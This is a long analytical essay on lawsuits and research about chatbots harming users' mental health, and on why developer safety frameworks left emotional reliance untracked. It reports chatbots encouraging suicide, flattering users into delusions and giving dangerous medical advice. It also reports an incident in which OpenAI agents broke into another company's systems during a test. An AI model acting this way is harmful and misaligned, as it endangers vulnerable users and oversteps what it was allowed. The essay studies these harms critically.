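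The Raines make a separate claim of failure to warn, which rests on a manufacturer's duty to warn customers about dangers it knew of, or could have known of given the science of the time. They argue that a warning about psychological dependence would have led them to supervise Adam's use or prevent it. That is plausible, since a warning to parents can work even if the user is unwilling to stop.

Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable company would have expected people to do with its product. Adam's parents need to show that it was reasonable to expect vulnerable teenagers to confide in ChatGPT during a crisis, even if nobody at OpenAI predicted what happened to him. They quote Altman saying that young people use it "as a therapist, a life coach". OpenAI also had tests for replies about self-harm, so it had probably considered that such conversations could happen. Its "unforeseeable use"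 defence would therefore have to rest on something more specific, such as the way Adam got around the safeguards.

Causation is probably the hardest part of the case. The parents allege that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. In California that generally means more than a remote or trivial contribution, but it need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim on their own. However, a factor generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, and Adam's history helps OpenAI argue that it would have. In a civil case, the jury has to decide only which account is more likely to be true.

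What OpenAI knew matters more for some of these claims than for others. A strict liability claim over design is about the product, so the Raines could in theory win it without showing that anyone at OpenAI had been careless. Their negligence claims depend on how the company behaved, and to win the punitive damages they want, they must show a conscious disregard for safety. Their suit also leaves places for ten unnamed employees, who they allege overrode safety advice or put engagement ahead of suicide prevention. The Raines plan to add the names when they learn them, for which they will need OpenAI's records.

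### The growing number of suits against OpenAI

More lawsuits followed the Raines'. In November 2025 the New York Times reported four new wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times. A Canadian mother has sued in California over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). A Californian man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Bowen Wan's parents sued in October 2026 over the medical advice she received.

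By then, Tech Justice Law, a legal nonprofit that also represents the Raines, had worked with other lawyers to file a dozen cases against OpenAI in California's state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of them are now coordinated as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Coordination lets one judge handle the questions that separate cases share. The families' lawyers could, for instance, request OpenAI's test records once and use them in every case. One settlement or unfavourable ruling could also affect all the families.

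On 14 October 2026 Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, which they expect to join the coordinated group. One is the Lebanese case mentioned at the beginning. The parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib say he had no history of mental health problems and had mostly used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies. In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoicism. They allege that over three months it steered him from the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later, and his parents say nobody warned them.

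The Habib case differs from Raine in two ways that could matter. OpenAI has pointed to Adam Raine's earlier risk factors, but Mathias's parents say he had none. Mathias also died more than two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o and some eight months after the Raines sued, so OpenAI will find it harder to blame an old model or argue that nobody had told it about the danger. But the public knows the conversations only from the family's description, and the claim that a police investigation identified them as a contributing factor also comes from the family. The exact wording of the replies will matter a great deal, because a teenager's interest in Nietzsche is quite ordinary.

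In several other suits, plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for one person's violence towards another. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT failed to connect the signs in its conversations with the accused gunman, Hindustan Times reported. Another suit concerns the Connecticut man mentioned earlier, whose suspicions ChatGPT had appeared to confirm before he killed his mother and himself. In a third, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

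Claims like these are harder to win than the Raines' claim because the victims weren't OpenAI's customers and another person chose to attack them. In the Florida shooting case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On 25 November 2026, after victims' families and survivors had amended their suits, the company again asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that established law did not recognise their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, Law360).

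OpenAI's position reflects a real difficulty, since a company that had to report every alarming conversation would have to watch its users closely and would report many harmless people. But its claim that it "could not have known" depends partly on what its monitoring detected, and OpenAI holds the records that would confirm or refute that claim. If the judge dismisses the suits, those records may never become public.

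### Eight states sue together

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day as the Habib suit. Each state filed in its own courts, but the suits share lawyers and large parts of their text. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. Bernard and Hendrix note that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims and may reach different conclusions.

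The states argue mainly that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging suicide and violence, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Users and reporters had publicized several of these harms over the previous three years.

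A case about misleading claims is easier to prove in one respect, because most state consumer laws don't require an attorney general to show that a chatbot caused a particular death. It can be enough to show that the company told parents its product was safe when it had reason to think otherwise. OpenAI's knowledge is therefore central. States are also less likely than a grieving family to settle just because a trial would be painful or expensive, but they do settle. Meta, for example, reached a large settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 over similar claims about social media.

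The states' complaints cover the risk of rogue AI agents as well as these consumer harms. The states say OpenAI's agents may commit computer crimes or act against users' wishes, and cite as evidence a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. AI safety researchers have usually treated rogue agents and emotional reliance as different problems with different experts, but a state's lawyers can treat both as examples of a company promising more safety than it delivered.

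Combining the arguments about children and agents carries some risk. A judge might find the evidence strong on one and weak on the other, and the broad argument could distract from the stronger half of the case. But it may also give the states a reason to demand documents about how OpenAI makes release decisions in general, a demand that a family suing over a single death would find harder to justify.

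### Whether any case has reached a verdict

As of late November 2026, no verdict had been reported in any case about a death linked to a chatbot. Judges had ruled on whether suits could continue, companies had settled, and one had gone bankrupt.

The closest comparison is a social media case. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had caused a young woman serious mental harm through features such as infinite scroll and beauty filters (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*). Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict is encouraging for the families because it shows that a jury can blame a product's design for psychological harm, even when many other things in a young person's life might have contributed.

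The argument in the Los Angeles case may not apply as easily to the Raines' and Habibs' cases. The Los Angeles plaintiff could attack infinite scroll without attacking anything that people had posted. The Raines and the Habibs object to the replies themselves, which again raises the problem of separating an app's defects from its expressions. The difference can also help them, because OpenAI's own model wrote the replies and the company can't blame another user for them.

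In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his internet-law blog about the Garcia ruling, Eric Goldman suggested that early wins might give plaintiffs "false hope", but also that plaintiffs' lawyers might overrun and destroy the AI industry. Both predictions remain untested. If the Raines' case reaches trial, a jury will have to weigh 377 flagged messages against 100 referrals to help, and OpenAI's staff may have to testify about who saw the flagged messages or the referrals.

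## How strong is the evidence that chatbots caused these harms?

A court has to decide whether a chatbot caused one person's death, but deciding whether chatbots harm users in general takes different evidence. The general claim is easier to assess as three questions: whether chatbots behave in ways that could harm someone in distress, how often people in distress encounter that behaviour, and whether it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

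Chatbots clearly behave this way, but researchers have only rough figures for how often people in distress encounter this behaviour. There is some evidence that chatbots affect people's judgement and relationships, but hardly any on whether they have increased the number of suicides or psychotic episodes.

### What simulated users can show

Evidence about how chatbots behave comes partly from chat logs collected by reporters and families, and partly from studies in which a language model plays a user in distress. In the simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, an AI judge rated 37% of replies as making further harm more likely and 53% as helping. The simulations covered four very different chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3 and Euryale, from a developer called Sao10K. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. In some high-risk scenarios,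 certain models made matters worse more than 70% of the time.

The researchers wrote the simulated users' messages to follow clinical staging models, which describe how a condition typically progresses. The psychosis model has four stages, and a person's risk of developing the full illness rises from 6% at the first to 49% at the last. The simulated users therefore deteriorated whether the replies were good or bad. The study's "worse" ratings are the judge's predictions about the replies, which did not affect anyone's condition.

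In Juneja and Lomidze's simulations, the persona responded to what Replika wrote. But a second model scored each of the persona's lines for how well it fit the character and the scenario, and requested a rewrite if the score was below 0.8. If Replika had persuaded a persona to call a friend, this check might have steered the persona back to its original problem. The researchers also chose Gemini to play the personas partly because it would stay in role without safety interruptions.

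Simulations like these are good at finding dangerous replies, and they let researchers test situations it would be wrong to put a real person in. But they can't measure how the replies affect people, because no real people take part.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI has far more conversations to search than any researcher. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. The estimates were percentages without a user count, but Sam Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The table combines the percentages with Altman's figure.

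| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

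The rows shouldn't be added up, since some users show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved, and that its detection system has to allow some false positives to catch enough real cases.

When a condition is rare, even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate estimates of how common it is. Suppose that 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. For every 10,000 users, it would flag about 6 correctly and 10 incorrectly, giving an estimate of 0.16%, more than double the true rate of 0.07%. A detector that missed many cases would instead tend to make the estimate too low. OpenAI didn't publish its error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether its estimates are too high or too low.

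Even perfect estimates would measure distress rather than harm done by ChatGPT. OpenAI counted signs of distress in what people wrote, which doesn't establish why they wrote it, although Windows Central described the 560,000 as people "actively turning to" the chatbot for mental health help. Someone who was suicidal before opening the app counts the same whether the reply persuades them to ring a friend or makes things worse. The attachment figure is a little closer to an effect, because people can't become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but it doesn't show whether they would otherwise have had friends to talk to or nobody.

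To estimate harm from the number of users in distress, one would at least need to know how often these users received a bad reply. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut replies that fell short of the company's standards by an estimated 65% in conversations about suicide and about psychosis or mania, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not report the original rates. A 65% cut could be a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. With 1.2 million people a week showing signs of suicidal planning, those rates would imply very different numbers of bad replies.

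In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, the earlier GPT-5 met the company's standards in 27% of those about psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the score doesn't apply to ordinary use. It is also somewhat uncertain what counts as a bad reply, since clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

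*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people with suicidal thoughts or other mental health concerns about the emotional support they got from chatbots. It found that 54% had experienced a chatbot normalising something harmful, discouraging them from talking to others or reinforcing an ungrounded belief.

The survey's high figure counts people who have encountered the behaviour at least once, so the behaviour can be rare in any one conversation and still reach most regular users. If it occurred in one conversation in a hundred, someone who had held 78 conversations would have a 54% chance of having encountered it. The survey also depends on people recognising these replies, and someone whose false belief a chatbot has reinforced may not know it's false.

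Younger participants reported more of these behaviours and more negative outcomes, although they didn't use AI more often. The correlations with age were fairly weak (−0.23 and −0.24). Generic answers also correlated with negative outcomes (0.37). One participant complained that the chatbot repeated earlier answers instead of picking up where they had left off. A developer that gives its chatbot stock replies to make it more cautious could therefore still leave some people feeling worse. However, people who already feel worse may also be quicker to find a reply generic.

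### What the suicide rate can and cannot show

WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. The age-adjusted rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people, compared with 9.0 in 2019, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025).

If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at about that rate, then in a year one would expect

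800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 deaths.

If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, nearly 1,400 of its users would still be expected to die by suicide each week. Some of them will have confided in it because they already used it for other things. If one in ten did, 7,200 families a year could find a distressing conversation on a relative's phone. Even a large number of such conversations is therefore weak evidence that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

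The figure of 72,000 is rough, because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population and suicide rates vary a lot between countries and age groups. The true number could be much higher or lower, but the number of cases reported in the press would be surprising only if the figure were hundreds of times too high.

The same arithmetic helps interpret OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. There may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. For 72,000 deaths, that would mean more than 1.4 million attempts a year, or about 28,000 a week. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million users a week is more than 40 times as high. Most of those users presumably don't attempt suicide that week, and many may be counted week after week.

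The fact that there are only a few dozen lawsuits, compared with 72,000 deaths, doesn't show that chatbots are fairly safe. The calculation assumes that chatbots have no effect, so its result can't be evidence that they have none. The lawsuits also cover only deaths for which a family found the conversations and hired a lawyer, which could be a tiny share of the deaths in which a chatbot played a part.

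A harmful effect might not show up in suicide statistics. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year. Between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the world's suicide rate changed by 0.1 per 100,000, which is 800 deaths a year among 800 million people. A harm or benefit of that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. ChatGPT could also prevent a thousand deaths and contribute to a thousand others without changing the total.

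### What evidence could show an effect

To show an effect, researchers have to compare people who used a chatbot with similar people who used a different version or none. The most reliable way is to assign people to groups at random, since the groups should then differ only in their chatbot use.

Suicide is so rare that a trial would need very many people to detect whether a chatbot raised the rate. By the standard formula, researchers would have to follow about 260,000 people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 9 to 18 deaths per 100,000. To detect a 10% increase, they would need about 18 million people in each group, and no university could run a trial that large.

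A company like OpenAI has enough users to run a randomized experiment, and it already gives different versions of ChatGPT to different people. Deliberately giving suicidal people a version it thinks is worse would be unethical. But it could release an improved version gradually, in random order, and compare the people who got it early with those still waiting. It would then have to find out what happened to both groups, perhaps by matching accounts to hospital or death records. That would seriously intrude on users' privacy, and it would need their consent and outside researchers to run it.

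Researchers can also compare people who chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used years of public Reddit posts to compare people in communities such as Replika's with control groups who didn't use companion chatbots. This is better than looking only at companion users, because the control group shows changes that were happening to everyone. But someone might start using a companion because their marriage is failing, in which case their posts would have become sadder anyway.

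A smaller experiment can isolate one feature of a chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant did ten decision tasks, three or four under each of three conditions in random order. In one condition, they decided alone. In another, they first talked to a chatbot set up to be about as sycophantic as ChatGPT. In the third, the chatbot was also instructed to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. This design separates the effect of consulting a chatbot from the effect of extra sycophancy. The experiment also varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. However, the decisions were fairly artificial. One seems to have been about sending money that would double on the way but might get lost, which is very different from deciding whether to stop taking medication.

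### Randomised trials of chatbot use

In the best-known trial of how chatbots affect people's emotional lives, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations.

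Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they had more problematic use.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the lack of a difference between groups shows only that the type of voice or topic had no detectable effect over a month, not that using a chatbot is harmless. The correlation with heavy use is worrying, but the researchers didn't assign people to use the chatbot heavily, so the correlation may exist because lonely people talk to ChatGPT more.

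The trial is also too small and too short to provide evidence about the most serious cases. At the world's average suicide rate, the expected number of suicides among 981 people in four weeks is 0.007. Participants averaged roughly 300 messages each over the month, about as many as Bowen Wan, the woman with epilepsy who asked ChatGPT about her medication, sent in a day and a half.

The evidence on sycophantic advice is stronger because the experimenters controlled how sycophantic the chatbot was. Myra Cheng and her colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people in a 2025 preprint. In one, participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the findings, saying that a chatbot that fully affirmed people's opinions encouraged them to shift responsibility and justify themselves, and made them less willing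 to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more.

These experiments measured effects on what people think and intend right after a conversation, and most people who feel a bit too sure of themselves after a quarrel aren't seriously harmed. But the experiments support one step in the explanation of chatbot-related delusions, which is that agreement from a chatbot can shift what a person believes about their own life. They also suggest why users are unlikely to correct the problem themselves. If flattery increases trust, the people it misleads most may be the least likely to complain.

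*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of language models that adapt to the individual, is one of the few experiments that follow people over several sessions. Participants felt closer to the model as the sessions went on and told it more about themselves, to about the same degree in every experimental group. Repeated use, without any special personalisation, may therefore be enough for people to start treating a model as a confidant. The study does not claim that closeness caused the disclosure, or the other way round.

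### Cohorts and case reports

Earlier evidence on companion apps did not settle whether relief from loneliness might lead people to lose friendships in the longer run. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to an answer. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later on average. They concluded that people who kept up their AI companionship had lower well-being because they had less contact with other people.

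A year is long enough for a friendship to lapse, and the finding is in the direction critics of companion apps expected. But 63% of the original participants didn't take part in the second survey. The results would overstate the harm if people who had recovered lost interest in both the app and the study, and understate it if those who became very unwell dropped out. Two surveys also make it hard to establish the order of events. People may have seen less of their friends because they were talking to Character.AI, or because they were already becoming depressed and only later turned to Character.AI.

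Case reports are the main evidence on delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), one of the largest collections so far, contains 185 reports gathered through a survey, including accounts from users and from their parents, siblings and partners. Only 15 of the 185 featured Character.AI, which suggests that the problem is not confined to apps designed for companionship.

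Researchers then sorted these accounts into categories. Their codings agreed in 99.5% of reports on whether there had been self-harm, but in only 73.5% on whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs, which is the behavior said to cause the delusion. The full conversation would often settle such disagreements, but a relative filling in a form may never have seen it.

A collection like this has no comparison group, and it can't show how common delusions are, for the same reason the New York Times' count couldn't. Søren Østergaard's search of Danish medical records at least started from a known population of patients. A stronger study would take patients admitted with a first episode of psychosis and similar people who stayed well, and compare their chatbot use in the months beforehand. It would still have to account for the possibility that people use chatbots more because they are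 becoming ill.

### Measuring risk factors instead of harm

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes the evidence as fragmented and says that most of it records outcomes after the harm or benefit has emerged. Developers have to decide which replies to prevent before better studies are available. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers argued that developers should monitor something else in the meantime.

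*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a reply does harm depends on the user's circumstances and on everything earlier in the conversation. The developer can't see most of that. "I missed you" may be a harmless pleasantry to one person and part of a growing dependence for another. But the developer can see and change its own model's replies, so the paper proposes counting specific behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm and tracking how they accumulate over a conversation.

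They cite Jina Suh and colleagues' *Psychological influences of conversational AI* (2026) for their underlying view that psychological effects arise from the interaction between the user's situation and the AI's behaviour. Eugenia Kim worked on both papers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark based partly on discussions with more than 30 psychologists, takes a similar approach. It measures precursors of harm because measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

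Akpinar and colleagues chose eight behaviours. In four, the model claims to be conscious, have emotions, have a body or have lived a human life. In the others, it asks the user to stay for its sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

The detector first uses a simple classifier that takes little compute to pick out replies that might contain one of the behaviours, then a large language model checks only those. On replies labelled by a single annotator, 86% of its detections were correct and it found 76% of the real examples, averaged over the eight behaviours. With only one annotator, these figures partly measure agreement with that person's judgement.

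The researchers then ran the detector on three sets of real conversations, including one from Replika. It flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies in DelusionEval, a collection of chats involving delusions, and 1.5% of 10,066 replies in WildChat, a broad sample of ordinary conversations with older OpenAI models. The behaviours also clustered in DelusionEval. Once the model had asked a user to stay for its own sake, it was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply.

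The contrast between DelusionEval and WildChat is consistent with these behaviours accompanying delusions, but it doesn't show that they cause them. A user who believes the chatbot is alive will ask it about its feelings, and the model may go along with that. The WildChat figure also doesn't seem to match the detector's design. The detector counts a reply only when both steps agree, so it shouldn't flag more than the 0.4% of replies that the language model flagged on its own. The true rate in ordinary conversations is therefore uncertain, though both figures are low.

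Measuring risk factors is quick, doesn't require staff to read what users have written, and works for harms too rare or too slow to study in a trial. But it depends on choosing the right behaviours to measure. None of the eight covers endorsing a false belief or giving bad medical advice, so the detector could have failed to flag a reply telling Bowen Wan not to worry. Role-play is also a problem. In the Replika conversations, the language model flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a body, apparently in large part because of the kind of stage directions companion apps use all the time.

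Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that someone still has to test which patterns predict bad outcomes for users. That would mean following consenting users for months and checking whether those who receive more flagged replies end up worse off than similar users who receive fewer. Without such a study, a developer could eliminate nearly all flagged replies without knowing whether this had helped anyone.

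## Did developers overlook these harms, or know of them and rank them low?

Developers had described most of these harms in writing before newspapers reported them. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote two of the most relevant documents, and OpenAI produced a third.

In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a taxonomy of 21 risks. One was that people who see a human-like system as a person may rely on it too much or use it unsafely. Another was that a system could exploit the trust people place in it. The paper's discussion of bad medical advice included a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whether a fictitious patient should end their life. The chatbot agreed that they should. These harms had therefore reached the second of the five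 stages of developer attention described earlier, inclusion in a risk taxonomy, nearly a year before ChatGPT was released.

In April 2024, Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more detailed, book-length report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. It described several ways a relationship with an assistant could go wrong. The assistant could hurt the user directly, limit their personal growth or exploit their emotional dependence. The user could also come to depend on a service its maker had no real commitment to keep running, which is close to what happened to Replika's users and later to people attached to GPT-4o. The report was thorough work at the first stage, research, but it gave no one a score to check before a launch.

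OpenAI itself warned about emotional reliance in its system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, three months after the model reached ChatGPT. During early testing, OpenAI had seen people use language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company thought these remarks looked harmless but wanted to study the effect over longer periods. It added that talking to a chatbot might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human contact and affect healthy relationships.

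That puts emotional reliance at the second stage inside OpenAI, just short of the third. The company had named the problem and seen possible signs of it in testing, so it can't have overlooked it altogether. But it had not measured emotional reliance, though the same card rated four other dangers, including cyberattacks and persuasion. In its May 2025 post-mortem on the flattering update, OpenAI said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus", which is an admission about its priorities more than its foresight. It also said that it had not seen as much of this use a year earlier.

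### What OpenAI's framework requires of a risk

The second version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April, nine days before the flattering update began to roll out. It has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability can become a tracked category only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

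| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does emotional reliance meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Probably, though the path is well supported only for some steps |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm | Not in April 2025 |
| Severe | A plausible threat model in which the harm is severe | Only if separate deaths add up |
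| Net new | An outcome people could not bring about, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Dependence no, death yes |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI did not make the judgements in the right-hand column and has published no such assessment of emotional reliance.

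Emotional reliance on a chatbot could lead to harm if someone comforted by it sees less of their friends and then has nobody to turn to in a crisis. Experiments and surveys support parts of this causal path, but nobody has followed enough people through the whole path to say how often it happens. The criterion requires only an identifiable path, so emotional reliance probably meets it.

Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Under OpenAI's framework, staff try to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of a model, if necessary by testing a version that rarely refuses. This makes sense for weapons, but emotional reliance depends on what the model does by default in ordinary use. People also don't necessarily depend more on a more capable model. Replika's users were attached to it, although its technology was far weaker than OpenAI's.

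Whether the harm is severe depends on whether separate deaths are counted together. If 72,000 suicides a year are expected among ChatGPT's users, as estimated earlier, a 3% rise would mean about 2,160 more deaths, enough to meet the definition. Nobody has shown that such a rise has happened, but a product with this many users could in theory cause "thousands" of deaths through an effect too small for any one family or doctor to notice.

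A later companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets newer laws on frontier AI in California and the European Union. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The number is much lower, but the "single incident" requirement excludes most of the harms discussed here. If a thousand people died separately at home, each death would count as its own incident, unless a regulator treated one faulty model as the incident.

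Under a strict reading of OpenAI's novelty criterion, emotional reliance is not new, because people were already attached to companion apps in 2021. But the wording also covers outcomes that were impossible at the same scale or cost. In 2021 there was no fluent companion that remembered its user and was free to hundreds of millions of people.

Whether emotional reliance meets the last criterion depends on how one describes the harm. Dependence doesn't meet it, because it builds up slowly and a person may recover. A suicide does, because it is irremediable, but the claim about cause is then much harder to support. A team applying these criteria in good faith could easily have rejected emotional reliance, and would have had to interpret several of them loosely to include it.

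### The removal of persuasion

Before April 2025, persuasion was the framework's only category about a model's effects on people's minds. The GPT-4o system card rated the model "medium" on persuasion, its highest rating in any category. The second version of the framework removed the category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, says the company would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework itself says only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criteria they fail. The same passage mentions emotional well-being as something OpenAI studies elsewhere.

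Reporters treated the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework mainly as a story about propaganda. Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in the headline of their Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, measurable threats that satisfy every criterion. He was "definitely not okay" with dropping persuasion, which OpenAI had not even kept as a research category, its name for risks that need more study before it can track them. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI from measuring it.

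Keeping the category would probably not have stopped the flattering update. A persuasion test measures whether a model can change someone's mind, whereas a flattering model mostly agrees with what the person already thinks. The framework applies only to models and updates that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds, and the April update might not have qualified for testing because it changed ChatGPT's manner far more than its abilities. Still, a team responsible for measuring the model's influence on users would have had a reason to look at flattery and a way to report it to people who could delay a launch.

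The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, also promised a dedicated workstream to identify new categories of risk ("unknown unknowns") as they emerged, which might have helped. The 2025 version says that OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically or when it learns significant new information. But any new category has to meet the five criteria, so a team could discover a new harm and still have to leave it out.

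### How Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks compare

Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company says reached version 3.2 in April 2026. The policy focuses on catastrophic risks but states that the company considers other risks important too. It refers other concerns to Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to the company's research on societal impacts. Emotional reliance is therefore outside this framework too, though Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about where such a harm should be handled.

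Google DeepMind comes closest to covering influence over an individual. In September 2025 it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the level of ability at which a model may pose severe risk unless the company takes precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions". Apart from the requirement of severe scale, this could almost describe the case of Eugene Torres, whom ChatGPT told over a period of weeks that reality was a simulation.

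But the risk must come from misuse, which the current version (3.1) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. Torres's case involved a user and a chatbot but no threat actor. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for significant but less extreme risks. These thresholds so far cover weapons, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), but not manipulation, though Google DeepMind says it may add others.

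Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that shows changes in people's beliefs can be measured. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a model or to a comparison without AI, and then recorded their attitudes again. A similar design with more sessions could test for emotional reliance. Such a study would be slow and expensive, but OpenAI took part in a four-week trial of that general kind before it published its April 2025 framework.

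Oddly, researchers at the same laboratory had written two of the fullest early accounts of how a chatbot could harm its own user. Google says its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside the framework. They may, but outsiders can't easily check whether any of them includes a test for dependence that could block a release.

### Who gets hurt, and how fast

These frameworks leave out some harms because of four assumptions in their threat models. Developers rarely state these assumptions outright, and each is reasonable for at least some of the dangers they track.

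The first assumption is that the user is the attacker and other people are the victims. OpenAI's framework describes planned safeguards for "two of the main ways" severe harm can happen: a malicious user exploits the model, or a misaligned model causes the harm by itself. Against malicious users, OpenAI proposes training the model to refuse, monitoring for abuse, and giving risky capabilities only to people it trusts.

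None of these would have done much for Bowen Wan, the software engineer who asked ChatGPT about cutting back her epilepsy medication. She needed better answers. She had no bad intentions to detect and would have passed any check on whether OpenAI could trust her. A user in distress sometimes does resemble an attacker, for example by rephrasing a question the chatbot has refused. But if the developer suspends the account, as it might a fraudster's, it may cut off someone who most needs a person or a service to contact them.

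One could call a flattering chatbot misaligned, since flattery violated OpenAI's Model Spec. But the framework's suggested safeguards for misaligned models deal mostly with a model that acts on its own, deceives its overseers or gets round its controls. For instance, a developer might show that a model is safe because it can't carry out tasks autonomously, but a chatbot without that ability can still tell a man he is a divine messenger.

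The second assumption is that harm happens in one reply. This is roughly true of a request to help build a weapon, since a single answer could contain the dangerous part. A test for this kind of harm can be a list of separate requests, each of which the model passes or fails. But a reply that is harmless on the first evening may be harmful three months later, when the user has stopped calling anyone else. A test that includes only the latest message can't distinguish the two cases.

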